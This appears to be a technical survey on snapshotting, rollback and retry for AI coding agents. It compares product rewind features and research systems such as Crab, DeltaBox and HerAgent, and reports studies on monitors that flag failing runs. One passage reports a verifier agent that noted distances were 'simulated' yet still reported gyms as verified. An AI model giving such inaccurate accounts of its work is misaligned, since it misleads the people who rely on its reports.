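Claude Code backs up a file before one of its editing tools changes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rewind undoes a shell command's changes to a file only if an editing tool had also changed that file in the main conversation. The wholesaler's agent would have upgraded the library and migrated the database through the shell, so a rewind would not undo either change.

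A rewind also usually does not undo edits by subagents, which are agents that handle part of the task for the main one. It skips files that are links to other files. Before version 2.1.216, it followed these links and could overwrite or delete what they pointed to. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

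Cursor's July 2025 documentation describes checkpoints that cover only the agent's changes and are separate from Git. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* says they work the same way in version 3. In another thread, *Critical Data Loss Bug*, Cursor acknowledged that undo sometimes deleted files instead of reverting them, and advised users to commit often before rolling back.

How often a product saves matters as much as what it saves. An agent in Claude Code or Cursor may take a hundred steps after one prompt, with only one checkpoint, at the start. The user can undo all the steps but cannot return to step 60. The open-source harness Cline takes a snapshot after every edit or command, according to its *Checkpoints* documentation, which gives the user many more places to return to. Cline can also restore the files while keeping the conversation, so the model still has a record of what it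 tried.

Codex restores much less. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for programmers who build Codex into other software, describes a command that removes the most recent user requests, and the work that followed them, from the context. According to the developers' note on that command, *feat(app-server): thread/rollback API (#8454)*, the software that embeds Codex has to revert the files itself.

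Codex once had an `/undo` command that also restored files. *feat*, a note by the developer jif-oai on the code behind the command, describes saving the files as a "ghost commit", a Git commit that belongs to no branch and so does not appear in the project's history. OpenAI later removed the command. According to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the command caused more problems than it solved, and Codex still had no production-ready undo in April 2026.

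OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* listed no undo or rewind command in May. It did list `/fork`, which copies the conversation, and `/diff`, which shows changes to the files. OpenAI says the Codex app has buttons for reverting changes through Git. In a later forum thread, */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a user notes that branching a conversation leaves the code changes in place.

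Replit saves more than the other four. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that each checkpoint includes installed packages and the contents of the database. A rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, so by default the wholesaler would get the old code with the current database. That default protects data entered since the checkpoint. Restoring the production database is a separate procedure.

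### Resuming an interrupted run without its programs

In their experiment with 50 interrupted Terminal-Bench runs, Wu and colleagues also tried restoring both the files and the conversation, and starting again from nothing. In each case they either replayed the agent's original commands or let a live model take over.

| What the agent had after the crash | Solved under replay | Solved with a live model |
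|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| A fresh start | 100% | 100% |

When the recorded commands were replayed, restoring the files let 21 more tasks succeed. The other 26 still failed because their commands depended on something that had been in memory, such as a running service.

With the files restored, a live model solved seven fewer tasks than a replay, even though it can restart a missing service. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's attempts to repair what was missing pushed the run further from its original course. The live model solved only three more tasks out of 50 with the files restored than when resuming with the conversation alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

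The fresh start was reliable partly because the researchers chose tasks that the model had already solved once. But it took longer because the agent had to repeat all its earlier work. Compared with an uninterrupted run, the median time to a solution was 1.81 times as long under replay and 1.55 times as long with the live model.

### Copying a disk and copying memory

Copying every file takes longer as the disk fills up. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs avoid this with copy-on-write. To take a snapshot, the file system marks the existing data as part of the snapshot and copies nothing. When a program later changes part of a file, the file system writes the new data somewhere else and keeps the old data for the snapshot. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a ZFS snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, even after a program had created a thousand files.

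Memory is harder to copy because running programs change it constantly. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool, pauses a group of processes and writes their memory to disk, along with details such as which files they have open. It restores the processes by recreating them and loading their memory back.

Saving a sandbox takes longer when its programs use more memory, and much longer when many sandboxes share a disk. When Wu and colleagues saved several sandboxes at the same time, 16 with 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 with 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

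A virtual-machine snapshot copies the memory of the whole machine, including its operating system. This avoids having to work out which processes matter, but it also saves a lot of memory unrelated to the task. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 1.07 seconds per save with E2B, a sandbox service built on virtual machines. Wu and colleagues report more than four seconds. The lower figure comes from a version that saves only the changes since the previous snapshot, which probably explains most of the gap.

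An extra second after every step adds about two minutes to a Terminal-Bench run of 117 steps. The delay is much longer on a busy server. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving files and memory after every step made Claude Code's runs 3.78 times as long as runs with no crash and no snapshots. Runs that crashed and started over took only about 1.6 times as long as that same baseline.

### Files and memory from the same moment

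A full snapshot is useful only if the memory and disk it saves match. Suppose the wholesaler's server is about to place an order with the supplier. A snapshot copies the server's memory, which lists the order as waiting. The server then places the order and records it in `stock.db` before the snapshot copies the disk. After a restore, the database lists the order as placed but the server's memory still lists it as waiting, so the server may order the same goods again.

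Dong and colleagues list other ties between memory and files. A process may have a file open, or its memory may hold code loaded from a file or the result of a test. Restoring only the files leaves the process holding data from file contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have changed since the snapshot.

The natural time to take a snapshot is between steps, when the agent has finished a command and is waiting for the model. But a server that the agent started earlier may still be handling requests, so the system has to pause the server too while making both copies.

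The copies of files and memory in a snapshot do not always have to be equally recent. If a step changes files but no process, a new copy of the files still matches the previous copy of memory. Crab, a system built by Wu and colleagues, uses this to avoid unnecessary copies. It records which copy of the files belongs with which copy of memory, and lets a snapshot be restored only when both are complete.

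The harness can also cause a mismatch if it runs inside the sandbox. Its memory changes at every step, so Crab ignores those changes when deciding whether to save. Otherwise Crab would have to save memory every time. A restore may therefore bring back a harness that is one step behind the files. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a file contains "a" and an agent adds "b". If the harness returns to the point before the addition but the file does not, the agent adds "b" again and the file reads "abb".

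Crab prevents this by recording every exchange with the model. When the restored harness repeats an old request, Crab answers from the record instead of rerunning the old commands. It does this until the harness reaches the same point as the files.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores

DeltaBox makes full snapshots fast by copying only what has changed. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in their tests changed 12.2% of the agent's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

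For files, DeltaBox uses an overlay file system, which stacks several folders in layers and presents them as one. Programs can write only to the top layer. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the file system first copies the file to the top layer and applies the edit to the copy, so the lower layers never change.

To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty writable layer above it. To restore them, it brings back the snapshot's list of layers and adds another empty one on top. Changes made after the snapshot are no longer visible because their layers are not in the stack. Switching layers during a restore takes 0.19 milliseconds, however old the snapshot is.

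Linux's standard overlay system cannot switch layers while programs are running, because it fixes the layers when it starts and does not allow changes while a file is open. Restarting the agent's process to close its files took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the tests. Dong and colleagues changed the overlay system to number each switch. When a program uses a file that it opened before the latest switch, the system looks the file up again in the current layers.

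For memory, DeltaBox uses `fork`, a standard Unix operation that copies a running process. The two processes share the same memory at first, and Linux duplicates a page (a small block of memory) only when one of them writes to it. DeltaBox pauses the new process and keeps it as a template while the original continues the task. CRIU writes another copy to disk in the background.

To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the files back and forks the template. The new process continues from the point at which the snapshot was taken. The file switch and the fork can overlap, but DeltaBox sends no commands to the new process until the files are in place. Otherwise the process might read or change files from the attempt it is meant to replace.

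The template stays paused, so DeltaBox can reuse it. DeltaBox can start up to 64 processes from one template in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and each process gets its own writable layer. It also takes a snapshot before it runs a project's tests and restores it afterward, which removes any temporary files the tests created.

### What DeltaBox costs

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other methods on SWE-bench Verified. The agent used tree search, trying several ways forward and repeatedly going back to earlier points. A run averaged 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

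| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the project folder and rerun earlier commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual machine with a disk snapshot | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 840 | 644 |
| E2B virtual machine | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

The agent did not have to wait for the 10.83-millisecond save, because DeltaBox ran it while the model was generating its next response. That time does not include the copy that CRIU writes in the background. Until CRIU finishes that copy, the snapshot's memory exists only in the template and would be lost if the whole machine crashed.

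Restore time depends on whether DeltaBox still has the template. If it has deleted the template to free memory, it restores from the CRIU copy, which took 9.29 milliseconds on average.

These time savings matter a great deal in tree search. Runs with E2B took 1.64 to 1.86 times as long as the model and its commands needed on their own, compared with 1.01 to 1.02 times for DeltaBox. Whether a restore takes 2 milliseconds or 425 makes no practical difference to an agent that goes back once an hour. Such an agent gains more from fast saving, since it may save after every step and rarely, if ever, restore.

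DeltaBox is also faster because it restores less. It keeps the virtual machine running and replaces only processes and files inside it, while E2B and CubeSandbox restore the whole machine. Waiting for the agent to respond after the machine resumed took 61% of E2B's restore time.

DeltaBox's file snapshots cover only the task's repository. The wholesaler's `stock.db` is outside the project folder, so restoring a snapshot with DeltaBox as tested would not remove the new column. The upgraded library would probably stay too, unless it was installed inside the project. The same layering could presumably cover more of the disk, but the published times do not include that.

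Forking copies only one thread, a single line of execution within a program, so the copy is incomplete if the program has other threads or has started other programs. In those cases, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU, which is slower but can save all the threads and programs. The wholesaler's agent would need CRIU because it has started a web server. A large server could well take longer to restore than the 9.29 milliseconds measured on the benchmark.

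Network connections do not survive copying either, because two processes cannot take over the same connection to a remote computer. DeltaBox keeps the connection to the model in a separate process that it never saves or restores, so the model's response can arrive during a snapshot without being lost.

### Saving only after steps that changed something

Crab takes ordinary snapshots less often instead of making each one faster. The text of a shell command rarely shows what the command will change, so Crab ignores the text and monitors what happens in the operating system to detect when a snapshot is unnecessary.

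Every request from the harness to the model passes through Crab. A new request means the agent has finished its previous step, so Crab checks what that step changed. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to record which files the agent's commands created, changed or deleted. It also uses Linux's record of which memory pages a process has written to, to check for changes in programs that are still running.

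Crab saves only changes that last beyond the end of a step. Running `ls` starts a process that is gone by then, so there is nothing to save. If the agent has edited `reorder.py`, Crab saves the files, and if it has started the web server, Crab saves the memory as well as the files.

Crab takes the snapshot while the model is working on its response. If the response arrives first, Crab holds it until the snapshot is complete, so the agent never starts a step before the previous one is saved. On a machine with many sandboxes, Crab prioritizes snapshots that an agent is waiting for.

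To evaluate Crab, Wu and colleagues recorded three agents solving 100 tasks each, replayed the recordings with one crash per task, and counted how many runs still ended correctly. This experiment was separate from the one with 50 tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab | Steps without a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
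| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% | 70% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

On SWE-bench, restoring files was enough because the agents rarely started programs that later steps needed. Terminal-Bench tasks often involve a running service, and most runs failed when process state was not restored. File snapshots may therefore be enough for a harness that handles ordinary bug fixes, but probably not for one whose agent sets up servers.

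The 100% figure shows that Crab rebuilt the sandbox well enough for recorded commands to work, not that a live model would solve every task. The result also depends on Crab detecting every change. Wu and colleagues checked this by hand on 2,063 steps and found no missed changes to files or processes. In 34 steps, Crab reported file changes when nothing lasting had changed, but each false report led only to an extra file snapshot.

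Even with a crash in every run, tasks using Crab took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted runs without snapshots. Most of Crab's snapshots cover only files and finish within a tenth of a second. Those that include memory take about 0.7 to 1 second and usually still finish before the model responds, though faster models would leave less time for them. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, some snapshots did not finish in time, and 5% of tasks spent more than 3.65% of their time waiting for snapshots.

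Crab also saves only between steps, so if the sandbox crashes forty minutes into a build, the latest snapshot is from before the build began. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, Crab restores that snapshot and runs the interrupted command again. Repeating a build only wastes time, but after a repeated call to the payment service, the wholesaler might pay another $40.

Dong and colleagues describe Crab and DeltaBox as complementary. A combined system could use Crab's monitoring to decide when to save and DeltaBox's layers and templates to save quickly, although neither paper tests this combination.

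### Memory, disk space and secrets

Each DeltaBox template keeps the memory pages that the agent has since changed. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original level within 28 snapshots, and would have kept growing until the machine ran out of memory. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates by deleting the least recently used ones, and it can delete snapshots that the search will not return to.

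DeltaBox can also skip snapshots after commands that only read, such as `cat` and `grep`. Snapshots after such commands made up 77% of the total in one test. DeltaBox recognizes these commands from a fixed list, so it still takes a full snapshot after a Python script that only prints a number. Crab would normally skip that snapshot because it checks what the script did. To return to a step without a snapshot, DeltaBox restores the last full snapshot before it and reruns the read-only commands that followed. Dong and colleagues left this option off in their main tests because it makes restores slower.

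Copy-on-write snapshots take up little disk space at first, but they keep old data that the file system would otherwise delete. If the wholesaler's `stock.db` is 2 GB and an update rewrites every row, the old and new versions together take up about 4 GB for as long as the snapshot exists.

Overlay systems can be more wasteful, because on some file systems they must copy the entire 2 GB database to the new layer before changing one row. DeltaBox copies only the 4 KB blocks that change because it uses XFS, a file system that can share the unchanged parts of a file between layers.

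Long runs create a further problem, because a snapshot that contains only changes needs the earlier ones it builds on. DeltaBox therefore has to check for dependencies before it deletes anything. Restoring from CRIU also gets slower as the chain of saved changes grows, so DeltaBox shortens the chain by merging old copies. DeltaBox's file system allows at most 500 layers. The tests needed at most 15, but a run lasting many hours could reach the limit if it changed files in hundreds of steps and nothing merged the layers.

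Snapshots can also expose secrets. The wholesaler's web server needs a key to use the payment service, and it keeps that key in memory while it runs. A full snapshot copies the key to disk, even if the owner never wrote it to a file. Anyone who can read the snapshot can then use the key to make payments. File snapshots carry a similar risk, because Git saves a file of passwords unless the project lists it as ignored. According to jif-oai's note, Codex's ghost commits could be made to include even ignored files.

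Deleting a key from the project does not delete it from earlier snapshots. If the owner replaces the key at the payment company, the copies in those snapshots stop working, which is safer than trying to find them all. But restoring an earlier snapshot brings the old key back, and payments will fail until someone enters the new one.

DeltaBox reduces the exposure a little by handling the connection to the model provider in a separate network process. That process is never part of a snapshot, so the provider's key presumably stays out too. This does not protect keys that the agent's own programs use.

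Deleting snapshots sooner limits how long a stolen copy is useful and frees disk space, but it also gives the owner less time to restore an earlier state. Claude Code keeps snapshots for about 30 days by default, so a user who finds a damaged file after six weeks would need another copy, such as a Git commit.

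## Noticing an error and choosing where to return

Restoring a snapshot removes an error only if the snapshot is older than the error. Suppose the wholesaler's harness takes a snapshot after every step. At step 7 the agent's migration sets every item's reorder level to zero, and at step 16 a test order fails to appear. The nine snapshots from steps 7 to 15 all contain the zeros, so restoring the newest would not remove the error. The last good snapshot is from step 6.

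These step numbers are typical, since they match the medians for the decisive error and the first visible sign in the failed Terminal-Bench runs. A harness therefore has to detect a problem and also find how far back its cause lies.

### How saving work also saves errors

Frequent snapshots protect against crashes. If the machine loses power, the newest snapshot is normally the best one to restore, because nothing was wrong with the agent's work. But after the agent makes a mistake, every snapshot since then is bad, and frequent saving makes it more likely that the newest one is among them. If the wholesaler's harness had saved only every 20 steps, its newest snapshot at step 16 would have been the original state, which has no zeros but also none of the agent's first six steps of good work.

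A snapshot that covers more of the machine can preserve more errors. Suppose the web server has loaded the wrong reorder levels into memory and someone then corrects them in the database. Restoring a full snapshot taken at that point brings back the server's memory, including the wrong levels. After restoring a file-system snapshot, the owner has to restart the server, which then reads the correct levels.

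A coding agent can repeat an error even when it restarts from a snapshot taken before the error. An ordinary program with a bug usually fails again if it starts from the same state with the same input. A coding agent has a better chance of avoiding the error, because a model's output usually varies between attempts. But if the saved context already contains a mistaken plan, most attempts may follow that plan.

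### A monitor for runs in progress

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a separate model could detect a failing run in time. They cut off 600 finished Terminal-Bench runs, half of them failures, at different points to make 2,659 partial runs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each partial run without its outcome and had it judge whether the run had already passed lock-in. In one condition the monitor had only the task's name, and in the other it also had the task's main requirements.

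When the monitor flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had locked in. The table shows the percentage it caught, by the cause of the decisive error.

| Cause | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 18.2 | 28.8 |
| Ignored requirement | 3 | 22 |
| Unchecked assumption | 15 | 32 |
| Capability gap | 12 | 30 |
| Environment | 38 | 42 |

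Obstacles in the environment tend to show in the agent's behavior, so giving the monitor the requirements added little in those cases. But a monitor that hasn't been given a requirement can hardly detect that the agent ignored it. A harness already has the user's request and can easily pass it to the monitor, though everyday requests are often vaguer than benchmark instructions.

The monitor was also late. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median warning time before lock-in was zero steps. Late detection is less of a problem when the monitor can trigger a restore than when it can only warn the agent. If the monitor flags a failure at step 20, the harness can still return to step 6, provided it has kept that snapshot. But the agent wastes steps in the meantime, and the right snapshot becomes harder to find.

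False alarms are a bigger problem for automatic restores. The monitor flagged 2–3% of the early partial runs that came from successful attempts. Half the runs in the experiment were failures, but a good agent may fail much less often, which would make a larger share of the flags false. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 100 runs and the monitor checks each run once. At roughly these rates, it would flag three failing runs and two or three successful ones, so nearly half of the automatic restores would throw away good work. Checking more often would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

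A flag from a monitor like this is therefore a better reason to pause and run a test than to restore immediately. The flag also doesn't show where the error occurred, because the monitor assessed only whether the run was lost.

### Evidence that agents did not use

The information needed to notice an error is often already in the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Most tasks were questions to research, and only some involved programming. Claude read each run in full and labeled it. The study has no independent human labels to measure the reliability of Claude's labels, although 88 of the runs did have human labels of the decisive step. In 52 of those 88, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label.

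In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form.

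Wang and colleagues also concluded that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and restoring would have repeated it. In ten of those, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task, so the restored team would have worked on the wrong task again. In the other four runs, the damaged state was shared by several agents.

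These are judgments about what would have happened, and nobody reran the agents to test them. "Replay" may be too strong a word, because a model does not always repeat its choices. When Shen and colleagues reran the failed matplotlib task from just before the misleading file search, the agent sometimes succeeded. The figures may also differ for coding agents, because they do more damage to files and databases, which a restore can repair. But the study gives a good reason to check the plan before restoring.

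It also shows that snapshots do little to reveal errors. Claude assessed that checkpointing would have both exposed and reached the fault in one of the 95 runs, while an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have done both in 70.

### HerAgent: returning to the start of a faulty block

One kind of coding work, installing everything a software project needs before anyone can build or test it, has a well-tested method for deciding where to return. A wrong choice early in the installation may cause no trouble until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up DataHub, a data catalog. At command 7 the agent installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The installation worked, but the project's website tools needed an older version, and the failure appeared only at command 14. Undoing the last command would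 have left the wrong version in place, while starting over would have thrown away the system packages the agent had installed correctly.

HerAgent avoids both by dividing the setup into blocks, such as installing system packages, choosing a language version and installing the project's libraries. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the project's files and writes the whole sequence of blocks. Each block has a script and a quick check, such as whether the testing tool can find the project's tests.
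2. HerAgent runs a block and its check. If both succeed, it saves the sandbox as a Docker image and moves on.
3. If a block fails, HerAgent tries a repair in the running sandbox. When a repair works, HerAgent adds it to the block's script, restores the snapshot from before the block, and runs the corrected script from there. It accepts the repair only if this second run also passes.
4. If the repairs keep failing and the evidence points further back, a model reads the logs and names the earlier block that it considers responsible. HerAgent restores the snapshot from before that block, repairs the block, and reruns everything after it.
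5. At the end, HerAgent runs all the scripts again in a clean sandbox, in case the setup worked only because of some leftover from a repair.

Each attempt allows at most 20 repairs in total.

The setup of Apache Cassandra, a database, shows why the fourth step is necessary. A command-line tool failed in block 5, and HerAgent traced the problem to block 3, which had installed an unsuitable version of a library. Blocks 3 and 4 had both passed their checks, block 3 after a local repair, so their snapshots looked good even though both contained the error. HerAgent restored the snapshot from after block 2, installed a standard release of the library, and reran blocks 3 to 5.

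HerAgent solved 70.4% of 54 project-setup tasks from SetupBench with GPT-4.1, while the general-purpose harness OpenHands solved 46.3% with the same model. But HerAgent got credit for a task if any of three attempts succeeded. It solved 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8% in the three individual rounds. If the OpenHands figure comes from single attempts, a good part of the difference comes from HerAgent's extra attempts. HerAgent also beat three specialized setup agents on their own benchmarks, by 1.1, 4.0 and 33.0 percentage points.

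A more informative comparison is between HerAgent and altered versions of itself, all using GPT-5.4 and the same number of attempts.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 90.7% |
| Single commands, with repairs added to the script | 77.8% |
| Blocks, but rewriting a failed block instead of repairing it | 74.1% |
| Single commands, undoing commands after a failure | 53.7% |
| Eight blocks with arbitrary boundaries | 48.1% |
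| One script, rewritten after a failure | 46.3% |
| Blocks, but without adding repairs to the script | 25.9% |

Undoing single commands after a failure worked much worse than repairing the live sandbox. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for Repo2Run, an earlier setup agent, where rolling back one command at a time improved results by only 3.1%. Snapshots between blocks helped only when the boundaries matched real stages of the work. HerAgent did little better with arbitrary boundaries than with one long script.

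Returning to an earlier block was rare. It happened in 20 cases across the four benchmarks, and 14 of them ended in success, a good result for runs that were otherwise stuck. Only two of the 20 were on SetupBench, so going back explains little of the high score there. Of the successful runs on SetupBench, 38.3% needed no repair, and nearly all the others needed only repairs within a block. Going back is also slow. It took an average of 10 to 38 minutes on three of the benchmarks, whereas a local repair took less than five, so it makes sense to try a local repair first. On Repo2Run's benchmark, failed projects went through an average of 7.2 repairs and successful ones 2.1, which suggests that after several failed repairs the cause probably lies further back.

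Setup work suits this method especially well because its stages are known in advance and each has an obvious quick check. Adding a feature or fixing a bug has less structure, but the same idea can still help. The wholesaler's agent could have treated the migration as a block and checked afterward that the reorder levels were above zero, which would have stopped the run at step 7.

### Other ways to choose a snapshot

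| Rule | Where the harness returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newest snapshot | The last save | Contains any error that took time to appear |
| Last passing test | The last save at which the tests passed | The tests may not cover the error |
| Agent's choice | Wherever the agent asks | The agent may still hold the mistaken belief |
| Separate model's choice | The save that a reviewing model prefers | The model may blame the wrong step |
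| Search with a check | The newest save that passes a check for this error | Needs a check that works on unfinished code |

Returning to the last passing test is simple and requires no judgment from a model. But in the Cassandra case, it would have meant restoring the snapshot from after block 4, two blocks too late. The wholesaler's old tests predate the feature, so they would probably also pass with every reorder level at zero.

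The agent has the most information about what it was trying to do, and *AgentRewind* (2026) lets it return to an earlier checkpoint with a record of its previous attempts. But an agent that has not detected its mistake has no reason to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the decision to a separate reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the agent. The agent can request a return but cannot carry it out. The reviewer also checks the run at intervals without a request, and sooner if its last review found signs of trouble.

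If the reviewer approves a return, a model picks the part of the run that probably contains the cause. It then reads a short description of each snapshot in that part and chooses the latest one without the problem. For the wholesaler, that would ideally be the snapshot from step 6, because any later one would bring back the zeros and any earlier one would discard good work.

Yu and colleagues tested this on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3. The agent solved 76.8% of the tasks with the full method, 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review, and 72.3% when only the schedule could. Choosing a snapshot in one pass, or always going back to the start, also led to fewer solved tasks and more steps. But the results for timing are uneven, so some of these differences may be due to chance. With reviews at fixed intervals, the agent solved 74.5% of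 the tasks when it could not ask for reviews itself and only 69.0% when it could.

The method may also be harder to apply to code. A short description of a ScienceWorld snapshot can list where the agent is and what it is carrying. A short description of the wholesaler's sandbox might list the migration as complete, which is true of every snapshot with zeros in it, but leave out the zeros.

Reading the record is an unreliable way to find the faulty step, as Shen and colleagues found when they asked four models to do it. A harness that relies on a model's answer could return a few steps further back than the model suggests. It would repeat a little good work but be more likely to restart from a point before the error.

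A harness can also find the right snapshot by trial. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes this for hardware faults that silently corrupt a calculation. The system restores the newest snapshot and continues. If the error reappears, it tries the next older one, and so on. With a coding agent, one retry is much weaker evidence of whether a snapshot is good. In the matplotlib case, 23 of 32 attempts from before the misleading search failed anyway, so a harness that judged the snapshot by a single attempt would usually have rejected it.

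Testing the saved state directly is better. The wholesaler's harness could open the database in each snapshot and look for reorder levels above zero. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) that a binary search makes this faster. The harness tests the middle snapshot, discards the half that cannot contain the boundary between good and bad, and repeats. With 64 snapshots, it needs about six tests instead of up to 64. Programmers use `git bisect` to search a project's history for a bug in the same way.

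Binary search for the first bad snapshot works only if the error persists in every later one. The test run on each snapshot also has to work on unfinished code. For example, the project's full test suite may fail halfway through a correct rename, and the harness would label a good snapshot as bad. A narrow test for the specific error is safer.

### How many snapshots to keep

Whichever of these rules the harness uses, it can return only to a snapshot it has kept. How many it should keep depends on how long errors go undetected. In the simplest case, described in *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017), the system always detects an error within one interval between snapshots. Keeping the latest two is then enough, because the error can corrupt at most one of them.

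The same reasoning works for longer delays. Suppose the harness saves every *T* steps and an error takes at most *d* steps to appear. The harness can save at most *d*/*T* bad snapshots in that time, rounded up, and it needs one more from before the error:

*k* = ⌈*d*/*T*⌉ + 1

In the wholesaler's run, the error took nine steps to appear and the harness saved after every step, so it needed ten snapshots. If it had saved every five steps, three snapshots would have been enough, but the harness might have had to repeat up to four extra steps of good work.

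In practice there is no fixed maximum delay. Aupy and colleagues treat the delay as random, with short delays common and long ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). If the average delay is *m* steps, the chance that an error has spoiled all *k* snapshots is at most

*e*<sup>−(*k*−1)*T*/*m*</sup>

The table uses this formula to calculate how many snapshots a harness needs if errors take ten steps to appear on average.

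| Snapshot taken | To keep the risk below 5% | To keep the risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 31 | 48 |
| Every 5 steps | 7 | 11 |
| Every 10 steps | 4 | 6 |

The entries in each column cover a similar stretch of the run, about 30 steps for a 5% risk and nearly 50 for a 1% risk. A harness that saves more often has to keep more snapshots to go back equally far.

Faster snapshots can therefore make recovery less safe. Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk for a ten-day job on a large supercomputer that keeps only its last three snapshots. When a snapshot takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every good snapshot is about 1 in 2,600. When a snapshot takes one minute, the most efficient interval falls to under 35 minutes. Errors still take as long to appear, so the risk rises to about 1 in 2. A coding harness that switched to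 a faster snapshot system and kept the same number of snapshots would have the same problem.

The formula is only a rough guide for coding agents, because nobody has shown that their errors follow this distribution. More than a quarter of the failed Terminal-Bench runs showed no visible sign of failure. In those runs the error goes unnoticed at least until the final tests, so no fixed number of recent snapshots is sure to include one from before the error. A harness should therefore keep the original state for the whole run.

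A harness can also spread out the snapshots it keeps. Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping some older snapshots instead of an unbroken series of recent ones. A harness could keep the original and those that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps old. These eight would cover a Terminal-Bench run of 117 steps. If an error entered nine steps ago, the harness would have to go back 16 steps and repeat six good ones, which is little extra work in exchange for storing eight snapshots instead of more than a hundred.

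The harness should keep snapshots taken just after a successful check longer than other snapshots. Keeping several of these is safer than keeping only the latest, because checks can miss errors, as the Cassandra case shows, and the latest may already contain one.

Snapshots taken after a suspected error may also be worth keeping until the new attempt passes its checks. HerAgent deletes them as soon as a model identifies a block as faulty, so if the model is wrong, HerAgent has to redo sound work. Keeping them longer would only take up disk space.

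## Restoring a snapshot and trying again

Restoring a snapshot puts the agent back in the situation where it made its mistake. The second attempt can go better only if the model chooses differently, either by chance or because the harness has given it new information.

### The retry loop

A harness can combine saving, checking and restoring in one loop:

1. Save the context and the sandbox.
2. Let the agent work for one step or one stage of the task.
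3. Check the result. If the task is finished and passes the acceptance check, stop. If the result is good but work remains, go back to 1.
4. If the check fails and the run has reached its retry limit, stop and report the failure.
5. Otherwise, choose a snapshot from before the error.
6. Write a short note on what went wrong.
7. Restore the context and the sandbox, and add the note to the restored context.
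8. Go back to 2.

The harness has to produce the note before it restores anything, because restoring the context removes the record of the failed attempt. In the wholesaler's run, the harness returns the files, the database and the context to step 6, just before the faulty migration, and adds only a message that the last migration set every reorder level to zero. The agent then writes the migration again.

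### Why a second attempt can succeed

Restarting a crashed program often works even though nobody has fixed it. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) explained this by separating repeatable faults from transient ones. A repeatable fault, which Gray called a Bohrbug, makes the same operation fail every time. A transient fault, or Heisenbug, depends on temporary conditions, such as full storage or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. It usually disappears when the program returns to a clean state and tries again.

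At Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers, Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems. The logs came from the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. When one of the spooler's processes hit a fault, a second process retried the operation. Only one of 132 faults recurred on the retry.

Gray limited this claim to software that had gone through reviews, testing and months or years of use, which had removed most of the repeatable faults. Code that an agent wrote ten minutes ago has had none of that. If the wholesaler's agent runs the same faulty migration again, it will get the same zeros.

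But the model may write a different migration the second time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. This happened even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model produce the same output every time. Small differences in how the computer performs the arithmetic can change a word, and everything after it may then change too.

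Retries therefore help, but much less than they would if every failure were bad luck. One agent in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve about 88% of tasks within five attempts. It would also succeed all five times on only 0.5% of tasks, but it did so on 15.5%. Some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly hopeless, so many of its failures are closer to Gray's repeatable faults.

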